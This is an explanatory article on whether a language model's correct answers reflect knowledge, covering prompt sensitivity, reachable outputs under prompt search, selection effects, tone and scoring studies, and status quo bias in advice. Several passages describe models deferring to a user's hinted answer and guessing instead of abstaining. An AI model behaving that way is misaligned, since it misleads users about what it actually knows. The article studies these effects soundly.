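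The philosophers test whether a model is attempting a task by changing the input. If a model is attempting addition, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to output 57 still outputs 57 after the number changes, and one told to pick at random gives different answers to the same sum. Neither is attempting addition, so its correct answers don't show that it can add. The philosophers also want researchers to set this test in advance, and they are wary of ability claims when few outputs pass it.

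To apply this to the bridge, the user could use the historian prompt to ask for the dates of fifty other bridges. If 45 of the dates are right, the prompt clearly draws on something stored, although the 1932 date could still be a guess. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, and warns against reading a single failure as a lack of capability. The cause may be ambiguous wording, unstable generation or a fault in the software that reads the answer. A single correct answer, which may be a guess, is not enough to show a capability either.

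Robert Nozick's theory, published in 1981, suits single facts better. He held that a person knows something only if their belief tracks the truth, meaning that they would not hold it if it were false and would still hold it in slightly different circumstances in which it was true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations* explains that a belief that is true by accident fails this test because the person could easily have held it when it was false.

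Nozick made this condition depend on how the person formed the belief (*The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Baumann's *Is Knowledge Safe?* explains why with Nozick's case of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, her family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would still believe it. She nevertheless knows he is well, because she is looking at him and would have noticed by looking if he were ill.

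The method matters even more for prompted answers. Hans tracked the truth in a sense, because if the card had shown a different number, the questioner would have expected that number and Hans would have tapped it. But he did this by watching the questioner, not by reading the card. Likewise, if the bridge had opened in 1931, a well-informed user would have written "I'm fairly sure it was 1931", and a deferential model would have given the right answer again. To find out whether the model itself tracks the date, one has to keep the user's words fixed and vary the fact. Nobody can change when a bridge opened, but researchers can compare the model with a control model that never had the information. An ordinary user can instead change the hint to 1931 while the fact stays the same, and if the answer changes to match the hint, the model was tracking the user.

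The historian prompt avoids this problem because it contains no date. But the model answered 1930 to the plain question, and a belief that tracks the truth should survive a small change of wording. A defender could reply that the method is this exact prompt at temperature 0, which produces 1932 nearly every time, but if the method can be that narrow, any answer passes this part of the test. The search for prompts needed a limit for the same reason.

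The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a further distinction, between competence and performance. Fluent speakers know the grammar of their language but make slips when tired or distracted. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should allow for such slips too. On this account, the model may have the correct date and still have written 1930 by mistake, as Kevin might misjudge a vase in poor light.

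The distinction explains why failures are weak evidence, but people can also use it to excuse any failure. A fair excuse names an obstacle other than not having the answer, and removing that obstacle should also help on new questions. The documentation layout for sorting lists meets both conditions, since it raised GPT-3's success rate across many lists. But a critic replied that GPT-3 probably had no general method for sorting. He suspected it was drawing on compressed memories of programming tutorials, which usually show short lists of small numbers, and took its dependence on the layout as a sign of this. Testing longer lists would help decide between the two views, because a general method should still work on them.

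### Definitions put to the test

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests for language models and tried them on one fact, that platypuses are mammals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs, which contradicts its other answers.

| Definition of knowledge | What the model needs | Result for the platypus |
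|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | Confidence in the fact and everything that follows from it, with no contradictions | Fails |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in the fact and a sound reason for it | Passes, because its step-by-step explanation was correct |
| Belief that leads to good predictions | Mostly correct answers on relevant related facts | Passes, because most mammals do not lay eggs |
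| Belief from intellectual virtue | An answer caused only by aiming at the truth | No established test |
| Knowledge as a basic state | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Passes trivially if the bank is whatever the model outputs |

The model's answers are the same in every row, so two people can agree on everything it wrote and still disagree about whether it knows that platypuses are mammals. (The paper cites Nozick for justified true belief, although he is best known for the tracking theory of knowledge.) None of these tests accounts for how many prompts the questioner tried. The first comes closest to guarding against selection, because a user who has found one wording that works would still need consistent answers to every related question.

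Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were split, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. More people thought models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. The survey dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how either group would judge current models. Both groups liked the definition based on intellectual virtue, the one without an established test.

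### Prompting as an experiment

Some researchers think the worry about prompts is misplaced. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), Holtzman and Tan compare a language model to a newly discovered organism, because people trained it without designing its behaviour. They therefore treat prompting as a behavioural science and credit it with major discoveries, including that models reason better when they write out their steps.

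They respond to the charge of prompt-hacking, which means changing prompts until a study gives the wanted result. In their view, a model can answer only as part of a complete system that includes a prompt and a way of sampling, and if a better prompt gives better results, the system running that prompt has the capability. Similarly, computer scientists measure a program's speed on particular hardware.

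This is a sensible way to evaluate a product, because the company that sells it ships the prompt too, but it doesn't show where an answer came from. A model with "I'm fairly sure it was 1932" in its prompt is also a complete system that gets the date right, and part of that system is the user's knowledge. Holtzman and Tan's definition of a discovery offers a way to exclude such cases. The behaviour should be unlikely beforehand and predictable afterwards, so that others can use it reliably. A hint about the date of one bridge doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't help the model date other bridges.

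They also defend prompt sensitivity, the change in a model's answers when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning does not. A comma that looks meaningless to a person may have appeared alongside correct answers in the training data, so a model's response to it can reveal what the model learned. Their best example concerns ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 could decode some of these, which looked like a general skill. Other researchers then varied the shift and found that models did well with 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with other values. Prompting first suggested the ability and then showed how narrow it was. Finding that limit required prompts on which a general skill and an imitation of it would give different results, and someone collecting only successes would have had no reason to write them.

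### Which outputs a prompt can reach

How far a prompt can change a model's output is partly a mathematical question. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) study it with control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They take a fixed piece of text, x₀, and put a prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set, R(x₀, k), contains every output y that some such prompt makes the model, running at temperature 0, produce immediately after the text. Writing y into the output directly doesn't count.

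They measured reachable sets for the models Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all from 2023. The fixed texts were fragments of Wikipedia articles, 8 to 32 tokens long in the main test, and the target was always a single token. They gave a search program the target, and it looked for a prompt that would produce it, starting with one token and working up to ten. For the longer prompts, the program chose which tokens to swap using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the target's probability.

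| Target token | Reached with at most ten prompt tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | Over 97% | All three |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | At least 85% (89% for Falcon-7b) | All three |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% | Falcon-7b |

These are minimum figures, because the search can miss a prompt that exists. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

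The 97% gives the maxim little support, because most incorrect tokens, like nearly every correct one, have a prompt that produces them. The search program resembles a user who already knows the answer and can keep trying prompts indefinitely. For Falcon-7b, the correct token was reachable only about 1.1 times as often as a token from the top 75, and about twice as often as a token drawn from the whole ranking. These are likelihood ratios, so finding that some prompt produces a token is very weak evidence that the token is correct.

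Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what a prompt can do to self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Inside the model, each token is represented by a vector, a long list of numbers. Self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted mixture of vectors computed from the tokens. The output for a token in the fixed text is therefore a sum of two parts, one from the fixed text and one from the prompt. Suppose someone wants this output to be a particular vector. If the part from the fixed text points partly in some other direction, the prompt has to cancel that component. A target is certainly out of reach if, for any token i in the fixed text,

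‖component to be cancelled‖ > k · γᵢ, where γᵢ = (e^α / gᵢ) · σᵥ · Mᵤ.

Here k is the number of prompt tokens, Mᵤ is the maximum length of a prompt token's vector, and σᵥ is the most that the model's "value" matrix can stretch a vector. The term gᵢ adds up how strongly token i attends to the fixed text, and α depends on vector lengths and two more of the model's matrices. For example, if γᵢ is 2 and the component has length 6, prompts of one or two tokens cannot reach the target. A prompt of three tokens might, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The limit grows in proportion to k, so it rules out fewer targets for longer prompts. The theorem covers one self-attention layer, while a model stacks many such layers with other operations between them.

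The measurements are more informative about short answers than long ones. A "yes", a digit or the letter of a multiple-choice option is often a single token, so the results apply directly to tests that score such answers. At temperature 0 each prompt produces one text, so 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts can produce at most 10⁴⁸ different texts. There are about 10⁴⁸¹ possible texts of 100 tokens, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Long prompts can produce most of them, because a chatbot that follows instructions will repeat most texts that a user pastes in. What a correct answer proves therefore depends on how much longer and more detailed it is than the prompt.

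### Why harmless rewording changes answers

Bhargava and colleagues used a program to hunt for effective prompts. Most users only rephrase their questions, and Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why that can matter too. They compare the vectors, h₀ and h₁, that a model computes for two prompts with the same meaning. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point, gives the change in the log probability of the next token y:

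log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, or how steeply the log probability changes as the vector moves. The log probability can therefore change by at most about the steepness times the distance between the two vectors. If this product were 0.1, rewording could change the token's probability by only about 10%, but if it were 0.7, the probability could double.

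A model that placed paraphrases close together would keep the product small. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier does something similar with pictures of the same kind of object as they pass through its layers. Language models did the opposite. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to reduce the product. When Liu and Chu forced the two vectors to be equal at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording, which suggests that the distance is a cause of that sensitivity.

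The study tested four families of small models, of up to four billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of five datasets, using 12 prompt templates (the standard wording around a question). The template usually affected the scores behind the model's next-token probabilities more than the question did. Changing only the template can therefore change the answer a good deal without adding any information.

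A high ceiling allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one, and the straight-line approximation is reliable only when the two vectors are close, which they no longer are by the last layers. Still, Liu and Chu found that the ceiling correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, so it seems to capture something real in small models. It is unclear whether the largest current models spread paraphrases apart in the same way.

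### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model gives the right answer one time in four, and the user can recognise it. In ten independent tries, the chance that every answer is wrong is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the user has about a 94% chance of getting at least one right answer. In general, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each try and n is the number of tries.

The formula also applies to a user who wants a particular falsehood. If the model gives that falsehood one time in ten, the user has a 65% chance of seeing it within ten tries. A user who keeps asking until the answer looks right may sincerely believe that the model has finally given the true answer.

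A right answer is also weaker evidence when it comes after repeated tries. For the open question about the bridge, the likelihood ratio was 100 on a first answer. With ten tries, an ignorant model gives the right answer at least once about 10% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 10. For a multiple-choice question with four options, ten tries reduce the ratio from 4 to 1.06.

Selecting among prompts has a similar effect. If a researcher tests 20 prompts on 100 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 60%, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 69%. A researcher who reports only that score will therefore overstate the prompt's accuracy by about nine points on average.

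These figures assume that answers are independent, but real answers are usually correlated. A model that is right a quarter of the time overall may get a quarter of the questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, in which case asking again doesn't help. Or it may be right half the time on half the questions and never on the others.

| What the user keeps | Independent | Partly correlated | Fully correlated |
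|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer, given 1 time in 4, within ten tries | 94% | 50% | 25% |
| A wanted falsehood, given 1 time in 10, within ten tries | 65% | 20% | 10% |
| The best score among 20 prompts with a true accuracy of 60% | 69% | 66% | 60% |

In the middle column, the model gives the right answer half the time on half the questions, and the falsehood half the time on a fifth of them. The correlation between the prompts' scores is 0.5. In general, a correlation of ρ multiplies the nine-point excess by √(1 − ρ), so choosing among prompts makes little difference when they succeed and fail on the same questions.

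Rewording a prompt tends to make the answers less correlated. Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer each time, so it helps the user little. Liu and Chu found that a new wording can change the answer, which makes each rewording closer to an independent try. A follow-up that rejects the last answer can help even more than independent tries would. With four options, a model that never repeats a rejected answer must reach the right one by the fourth try, whereas four independent random guesses would include it only 68% of the time.

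Researchers can correct for selection among prompts by testing the winner on held-out questions, which played no part in choosing it. If all 20 prompts were equally good, the winner's average score falls back to 60%. If it stays near 69%, the winning prompt is better. Larger tests also reduce the effect of selection. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the best of 20 equal prompts would score only about 63%.

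A user without the answer key can still ask repeatedly and take the most common answer. Suppose the right answer appears 25% of the time and five wrong ones appear 15% each. Over many tries, the right answer will be the most common, without anyone having to recognise it. This supports the maxim better than one success in ten does, because the user supplied only repetition. The method fails if one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, since more tries will then only make the error look more certain.

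### How often models guess

The number of wrong answers available for selection also depends on how readily a model abstains when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. One of its metrics is how often a model guessed instead of abstaining on the questions it failed to answer correctly.

Suppose this rate is 60% for one model and 4% for another. Out of every 100 questions that each fails to answer correctly, the first gives 60 wrong answers and the second gives 4. A user looking for support for a mistaken belief is therefore far more likely to find it with the first model. If one guess in ten is right, the first model will also be right by luck on roughly 6% of the questions beyond its knowledge, compared with 0.4% for the second. A correct first answer would then favour knowledge over luck by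 about 17 to 1 for the first model and 250 to 1 for the second.

Such rates cover only questions that a model got wrong or declined, so they don't show which model makes more mistakes overall. A model that fails to answer 100 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on half of those gives 50 wrong answers, while one that fails on 600 and guesses on 11% gives 66.

These rates also come from a single pass through the questions, and users can ask again. If each try were independent, even a model with a rate of 4% would give at least one wrong answer in ten tries about a third of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that abstains once is likely to abstain again. But a user can also ask for a best guess, which may change the rate as much as allowing GPT-3 to object changed its replies to nonsense.

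## Experiments that change only the wording of the question

How much a user gains by rewording a question depends on how often a new wording changes the answer. To measure this, researchers take questions with known answers, ask a model each question in several wordings that mean the same thing, and count the correct answers under each wording. The more careful studies also repeat each prompt many times, because otherwise a difference between two wordings may only reflect random variation in the model's answers.

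The researchers fix the wordings in advance and use each one on every question in the set, so they cannot tailor a prompt to a question whose answer they know. This avoids the main weakness of the GPT-3 demonstrations. The results also indicate how many different answers users will have to choose from if they keep rewording a question.

### Early findings

The best-known early figure comes from Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the layout of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between layouts with the same meaning. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, describes this result and a larger study by Mizrahi and colleagues, who paraphrased the instructions and evaluated over 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks. The paraphrases changed the models' scores and rankings, so a company could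 sometimes put its model ahead of a rival's by choosing a suitable paraphrase. Larger models were no more consistent across prompts. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose results varied slightly more than those of a model a tenth of its size.

These figures are extremes. The 76-point gap is the largest across many tasks and layouts, and the largest gap tends to grow as researchers try more of them.

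In 2022 researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved models' answers to reasoning problems. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that small edits can activate abilities a model already has. This is a plausible case of elicitation, since the phrase gives no hint of any answer. But also in 2022, Webson and Pavlick found that models could still score highly when the instructions were nonsensical, so a better score after an instruction is weak evidence that the model understood it.

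### A hundred answers to each question

In 2025 a laboratory at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, began testing popular prompting advice. Its first report, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), put 198 questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The questions come from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the subject score 65% on it. Skilled people from other fields score 34%, even after half an hour with web access, and random guessing gives 25%.

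The researchers used four prompts. The standard one asks for the correct answer and ends with a line that sets the format of the reply. The second leaves out that line. The third begins "Please answer the following question", and the fourth begins "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each prompt, at temperature 0.

A model can answer the same question correctly in 60 of 100 attempts, so Meincke and colleagues used three standards for what counts as a pass.

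| Model and prompt | Right all 100 times | Right at least 90 times | Right at least 51 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | about 30% of questions | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, no format line | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard prompt | 30% | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no format line | 17% | 23% | 42% |

Changing the standard changed GPT-4o's score by about 17 points, more than any change of prompt did. Leaving out the format line lowered both models' scores considerably under the strictest standard but made no clear difference under the loosest. The line seems to have made the answers more consistent without increasing the number of questions the models usually got right.

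A model can answer consistently and still be guessing. If it picked one option at random for each question and always repeated it, it would pass about 25% of the questions under all three standards. GPT-4o's 30% under the strictest standard is not clearly better than that, but its 47% under the loosest standard is.

The two openings made large differences on individual questions. GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often on one question after "Please" than after "I order you", and 63 points less often on another. Over the whole set, these differences nearly cancelled out. The only clear overall difference was for GPT-4o-mini, which did about 7 points better with "Please" under the loosest standard.

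Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction. The largest of 198 differences would look impressive even if the opening had no effect, but if the runs were independent, chance would seldom produce a gap of much more than 20 points and could not explain gaps of 60. The runs may not have been independent, however. At temperature 0, the number of requests on the server can change the model's answer when the choice is close, so part of the gap could come from the server if the "Please" runs took place when it was less busy. Comparing the "Please" runs with a second batch of "Please" runs from another day would show how large this effect is.

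Neither opening contains any physics, so neither is a cue. But a user with the answer key could pick the better opening for each question and report a higher score than either opening gives over the whole set. Without the key, the user couldn't tell which to pick, because nobody has worked out what the questions that favour "Please" have in common.

Sadrieh found the same pattern across four other models. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every question, and on average 54% of the variation in results on individual questions came from which template was paired with which question. On two of the tasks that share was over 70%. Advice about which wording is best on average therefore helps little with any one question.

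### Steps, personas, threats and tips

Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarises its tests of three other popular prompting tips. Telling a model to think step by step brought modest average gains in models that do not reason before answering, but it also made their answers more variable, so a user who needs the same right answer every time may be worse off. Models that already reason gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. The phrase probably did elicit something in 2022, and developers have since trained models to reason step by step unprompted.

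Expert personas, such as "You are a world-class physics expert", did not reliably improve accuracy. Expert personas from the wrong field sometimes lowered it, and layperson, young child and toddler personas often did.

A model has the same information stored whichever character it plays, so the toddler's lower score confirms that a prompt can hide knowledge. The expert's unchanged score suggests that a plain question already reaches most of what the model can use on such tests. On this evidence, the user who got 1932 for the bridge by writing "You are a historian of engineering" more likely got lucky on the fourth try than found a prompt that retrieved a stored date. The evidence is indirect, since doctoral-level questions require more reasoning than recalling a date does.

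Threatening a model or offering it a tip made no significant difference on hard tests. Results on single questions again varied dramatically, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question. This may explain why the advice is popular. Someone who offers a tip after a wrong answer and then gets the right one has seen a real improvement, but almost any other change to the prompt might have produced it.

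### Separators, word order and medical terms

Many tests place a few solved examples before the question. Su and colleagues changed only the character between those examples, trying 30 of them, including commas, hash signs and question marks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from school to professional level, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the character, they could make any of the three models rank first. A version of Llama nearly nine times as large scored higher, but its scores varied at least as much.

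GPT-4o had the largest gap, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". Its average over all the characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an outlier. The question mark accounts for more than half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would fall to just under 6 points. The gap between best and worst can thus depend on one character, and a user who avoided that character would see much less variation than the 46-point gap suggests.

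Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, tested seven open models on a task that requires no stored knowledge. They asked whether a short list contains a given word, for example whether "apple" is in a list of four fruits. Each model received 8.7 million prompts covering every order of the list and thousands of templates in English and Python. Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for the smallest model to 99.9% for the best.

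The remaining errors depended on details that should not matter. Llama-3.3-70B correctly denied that "East" was in the list "Hearts, Clubs, Spades", but got it wrong when the list read "Hearts, Spades, Clubs". Some models did better when the list came before the question, and others when it came after. The prompt always contained the answer, so these errors cannot be due to missing information. A user can therefore get a false answer to a trivial question by shuffling a list, although this would take many tries with the better models.

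Evidence from a June 2026 study of medical questions is less certain. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded questions from MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical dataset, and put them to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models trained on medical text. The models mostly handled synonyms and simple paraphrases but often failed when the sentence structure changed or the text contained misleading context. In one example, a patient with a long history of smoking had the signs of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A model gave the correct diagnosis for the original text and after a change of vocabulary, but answered pulmonary oedema after a change of sentence structure.

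Some of the rewordings changed the meaning of the question. A program chose the synonyms, and it replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope". Adding misleading context also changes more than the wording. Because the models are old, the study is better evidence that medical training did not eliminate their sensitivity to prompts than it is of how a current chatbot would handle the same patient.

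### Rude and polite prompts

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), at Pennsylvania State University, produced the most widely reported result on tone in *Mind Your Tone*. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions with answers, then gave each question five kinds of opening, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "Hey gofer, figure this out." GPT-4o answered every version ten times, getting 80.8% right with the very polite openings and 84.8% with the very rude ones.

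A gap of four percentage points on 50 questions amounts to two questions. The statistical tests compared ten runs on the same 50 questions, so they could show that the gap recurs on those questions but not that it would appear on others. When Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test in February 2026, the gap nearly disappeared even on the original questions. Their longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), reports 82.2% accuracy for very polite openings and 82.6% for very rude ones. Neutral questions, previously in the middle, came last at 80.4%.

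The longer paper adds 570 MMLU questions, three more models and two more tones, flattering and threatening. The models had to reply with only a single letter. In a third paper, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) again used 570 MMLU questions, but with new openings, and told the models to write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Accuracy across seven tones, letter only | Accuracy across seven tones, with reasoning |
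|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% to 81.3% | 87.8% to 89.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2% to 82.4% | 86.2% to 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% to 90.7% | 87.7% to 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% to 73.0% | 85.3% to 88.3% |

The two models most sensitive to tone became much less sensitive when they could write out their steps. The openings also changed, so the reasoning may not explain all of the difference. No tone was best for every model. In the letter-only test, threats gave GPT-5-nano its lowest score and Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest, and flattery hurt Flash Lite most. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning, but they call this speculative.

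Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, also found little benefit from rudeness. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout generally did slightly better with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones. Most of the differences were not significant, and they shrank further when the researchers pooled results across subjects.

Tone had more effect on length. In the third Penn State paper, the average length of a model's output varied by up to 44.3% between tones, which affects what a company pays. Flash Lite wrote 35% more after the rude opening than after the neutral one, so Kumar's statement to *Fortune* that rude, urgent language leads to shorter replies is too general (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*). The rude opening also included an instruction not to "give any extra text", and that instruction, rather than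 the rudeness, may explain some of the reduction in the other models' replies.

By November 2026 most users could no longer get GPT-4o, and the tests with an answer key described here all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that does not show that they ignore tone. GPT-5-nano scored between 99.2% and 99.6% in every tone on the 50 easier questions, where it had almost no room to vary, but its scores ranged over 11 points on the MMLU questions. To measure prompt sensitivity in the strongest current models, researchers would need questions that those models get right only some of the time.

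### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the measured prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each, and scored the results in two ways. The first was the usual rigid scoring, which for multiple-choice questions took the option the model gave the highest probability, whatever the model would have written. In the second, another language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

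The difference was large. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, rigid scoring gave Gemma-2-9B anything from 25% to 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge. Twelve scores with so small a standard deviation cannot differ by more than about 2.5 points, so 1.7 is probably what the researchers meant.)

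Rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues measured how closely the ranking of four open models under one template matched their ranking under another, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A better scoring program can do nearly as well as a judge. On a mathematics benchmark whose program recognised equivalent formulas, both methods gave about 0.96.

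This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can create large gaps between templates. It casts doubt on early results that relied on such scoring, and perhaps on GPT-4o's 33% with question marks, if that character led the model to reply in an unexpected form. In the medical study, for example, the model kept the right diagnosis after a change of vocabulary but labelled it "My answer is" instead of "answer", the label it had been told to use. A program looking for that label would have found nothing. The low scores for threatened models in the letter-only test may also be partly due to the scoring, since a model that responds to the threat may not give a letter at all.

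The objection does not apply to every result. Hergert and colleagues counted replies without a clear yes or no as errors, but these were only about a tenth of the errors (0.14% of all replies). The rest were clear but wrong.

Hua and colleagues' check with human markers also limits their conclusion. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The researchers then counted the questions on which the model was marked right every time or wrong every time.

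| Benchmark | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |

The researchers call these rates high, but on GPQA Diamond the verdict changed for nearly half of the questions. No scoring program was involved. The figure is less alarming given that 12 templates give a model 12 chances to answer wrongly. If each template had an independent 95% chance of producing the right answer, only 54% of questions would be answered correctly under all 12. Still, a user willing to try 12 wordings could get both a right and a wrong answer to about half of such questions.

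GPQA Diamond is also the test on which "Please" and "I order you" made no clear difference to GPT-4o's overall score but changed its score on single questions by 60 points. The two studies are consistent. With sound scoring, a model's average over many questions depends little on the wording, but its answer to a particular hard question may depend on it heavily. Companies need the average to compare products, but it is less useful to a user, who usually has only one question.

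### Questions with no answer key

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can still check whether two wordings lead to the same advice. Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026) did so in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in *Environmental Research Communications*. In one of their prompts, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against it. In the other version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The same chatbot advised keeping it.

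ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 scenarios, which combine four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. In each scenario, the researchers raised the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and at every step they described the plan first as new and then as already in place. That makes 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 replies. Another model sorted the replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

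The chatbots supported an existing plan about 70% of the time and a new one about 34%. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two models released in 2026 showed the same pattern.

The study also reports that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. Support rates of 70% and 34% give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. The higher figure probably comes from comparing the two versions of each scenario before averaging. For most readers, "twice as often" is the clearer summary.

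It is harder to call this an error without an answer key. An existing policy has usually gone through some approval process, and repealing it has its own drawbacks, so a careful human adviser might also treat the two cases differently. The wording may therefore have added relevant information. But a good adviser would explain that the answer depends on what is already in place, and a staffer who sees only one version has no reason to suspect that it does. The researchers found no strong sign of the lean in recipes or home heating, and they call a similar result for electric cars tentative.

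In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests asking the chatbot to make the case for something new. That would counter the lean against change, but it also tells the model which side to support. Asking the question both ways is a better check. If the advice changes, the user knows that it depends on the description and has to decide whether the difference between the descriptions justifies different advice.

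Other studies found that the form of a request can matter as much as the description. Models' advice on moral dilemmas changed depending on whether the question was framed as a "yes" or a "no", according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. People did not show this bias, but like the models, they tended to prefer doing nothing.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compares requests for an argument with requests for advice. The researchers took 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers, and first had six models choose a side on each. When asked for an argument, every model argued either side at close to full strength, and its own choice made almost no difference. When a user facing the decision said which way they were leaning and asked for advice, each of the six models shifted towards the side that model had chosen.

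A user can therefore get support for any view by asking the model to argue for it. Asking for advice brings in the model's own position, which is less convenient for a user who wants support but no more likely to be right, because these questions have no answer key.

### Many prompts instead of the best one

The simplest remedy is to test a model with many prompts and publish the whole distribution of scores. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that results from a single template give an unreliable picture of what a model can do. In the separator test, GPT-4o's best score was 79%. Reporting the average of 69% and the low of 33% as well would show readers that 79% required a favorable separator character. Publishing only the best score also overstates accuracy because the highest of many scores is partly the result of chance.

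This doesn't require hundreds of prompts. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave much the same spread of scores and consistency of rankings as more than 100. But a distribution of average scores would have hidden the 60-point swings on single questions in the Wharton test, so researchers who want to inform users should also report how many questions change from right to wrong.

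Users can apply a version of this by asking the same question in several wordings and taking the most common answer. Sadrieh describes one such method, *Ask Me Anything*, in which combining imperfect prompts worked better than using one carefully tuned prompt, though each wording requires another run. Stating the format plainly can also help. When Su and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B which character separated the examples, its MMLU score rose by 14 points.

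These remedies don't change the model. Sadrieh's thesis, which appeared online in October 2026, tries to remove the sensitivity to wording through training. The usual approach is to train a model on many paraphrases of each instruction. Each paraphrase leads to slightly different adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two paraphrases led to adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

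His first method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest adjustments, finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three paraphrases produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −2 to the same parameter, a plain average gives +1. Prompt-TIES averages only the two positive adjustments and gets +2.5. His second method, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

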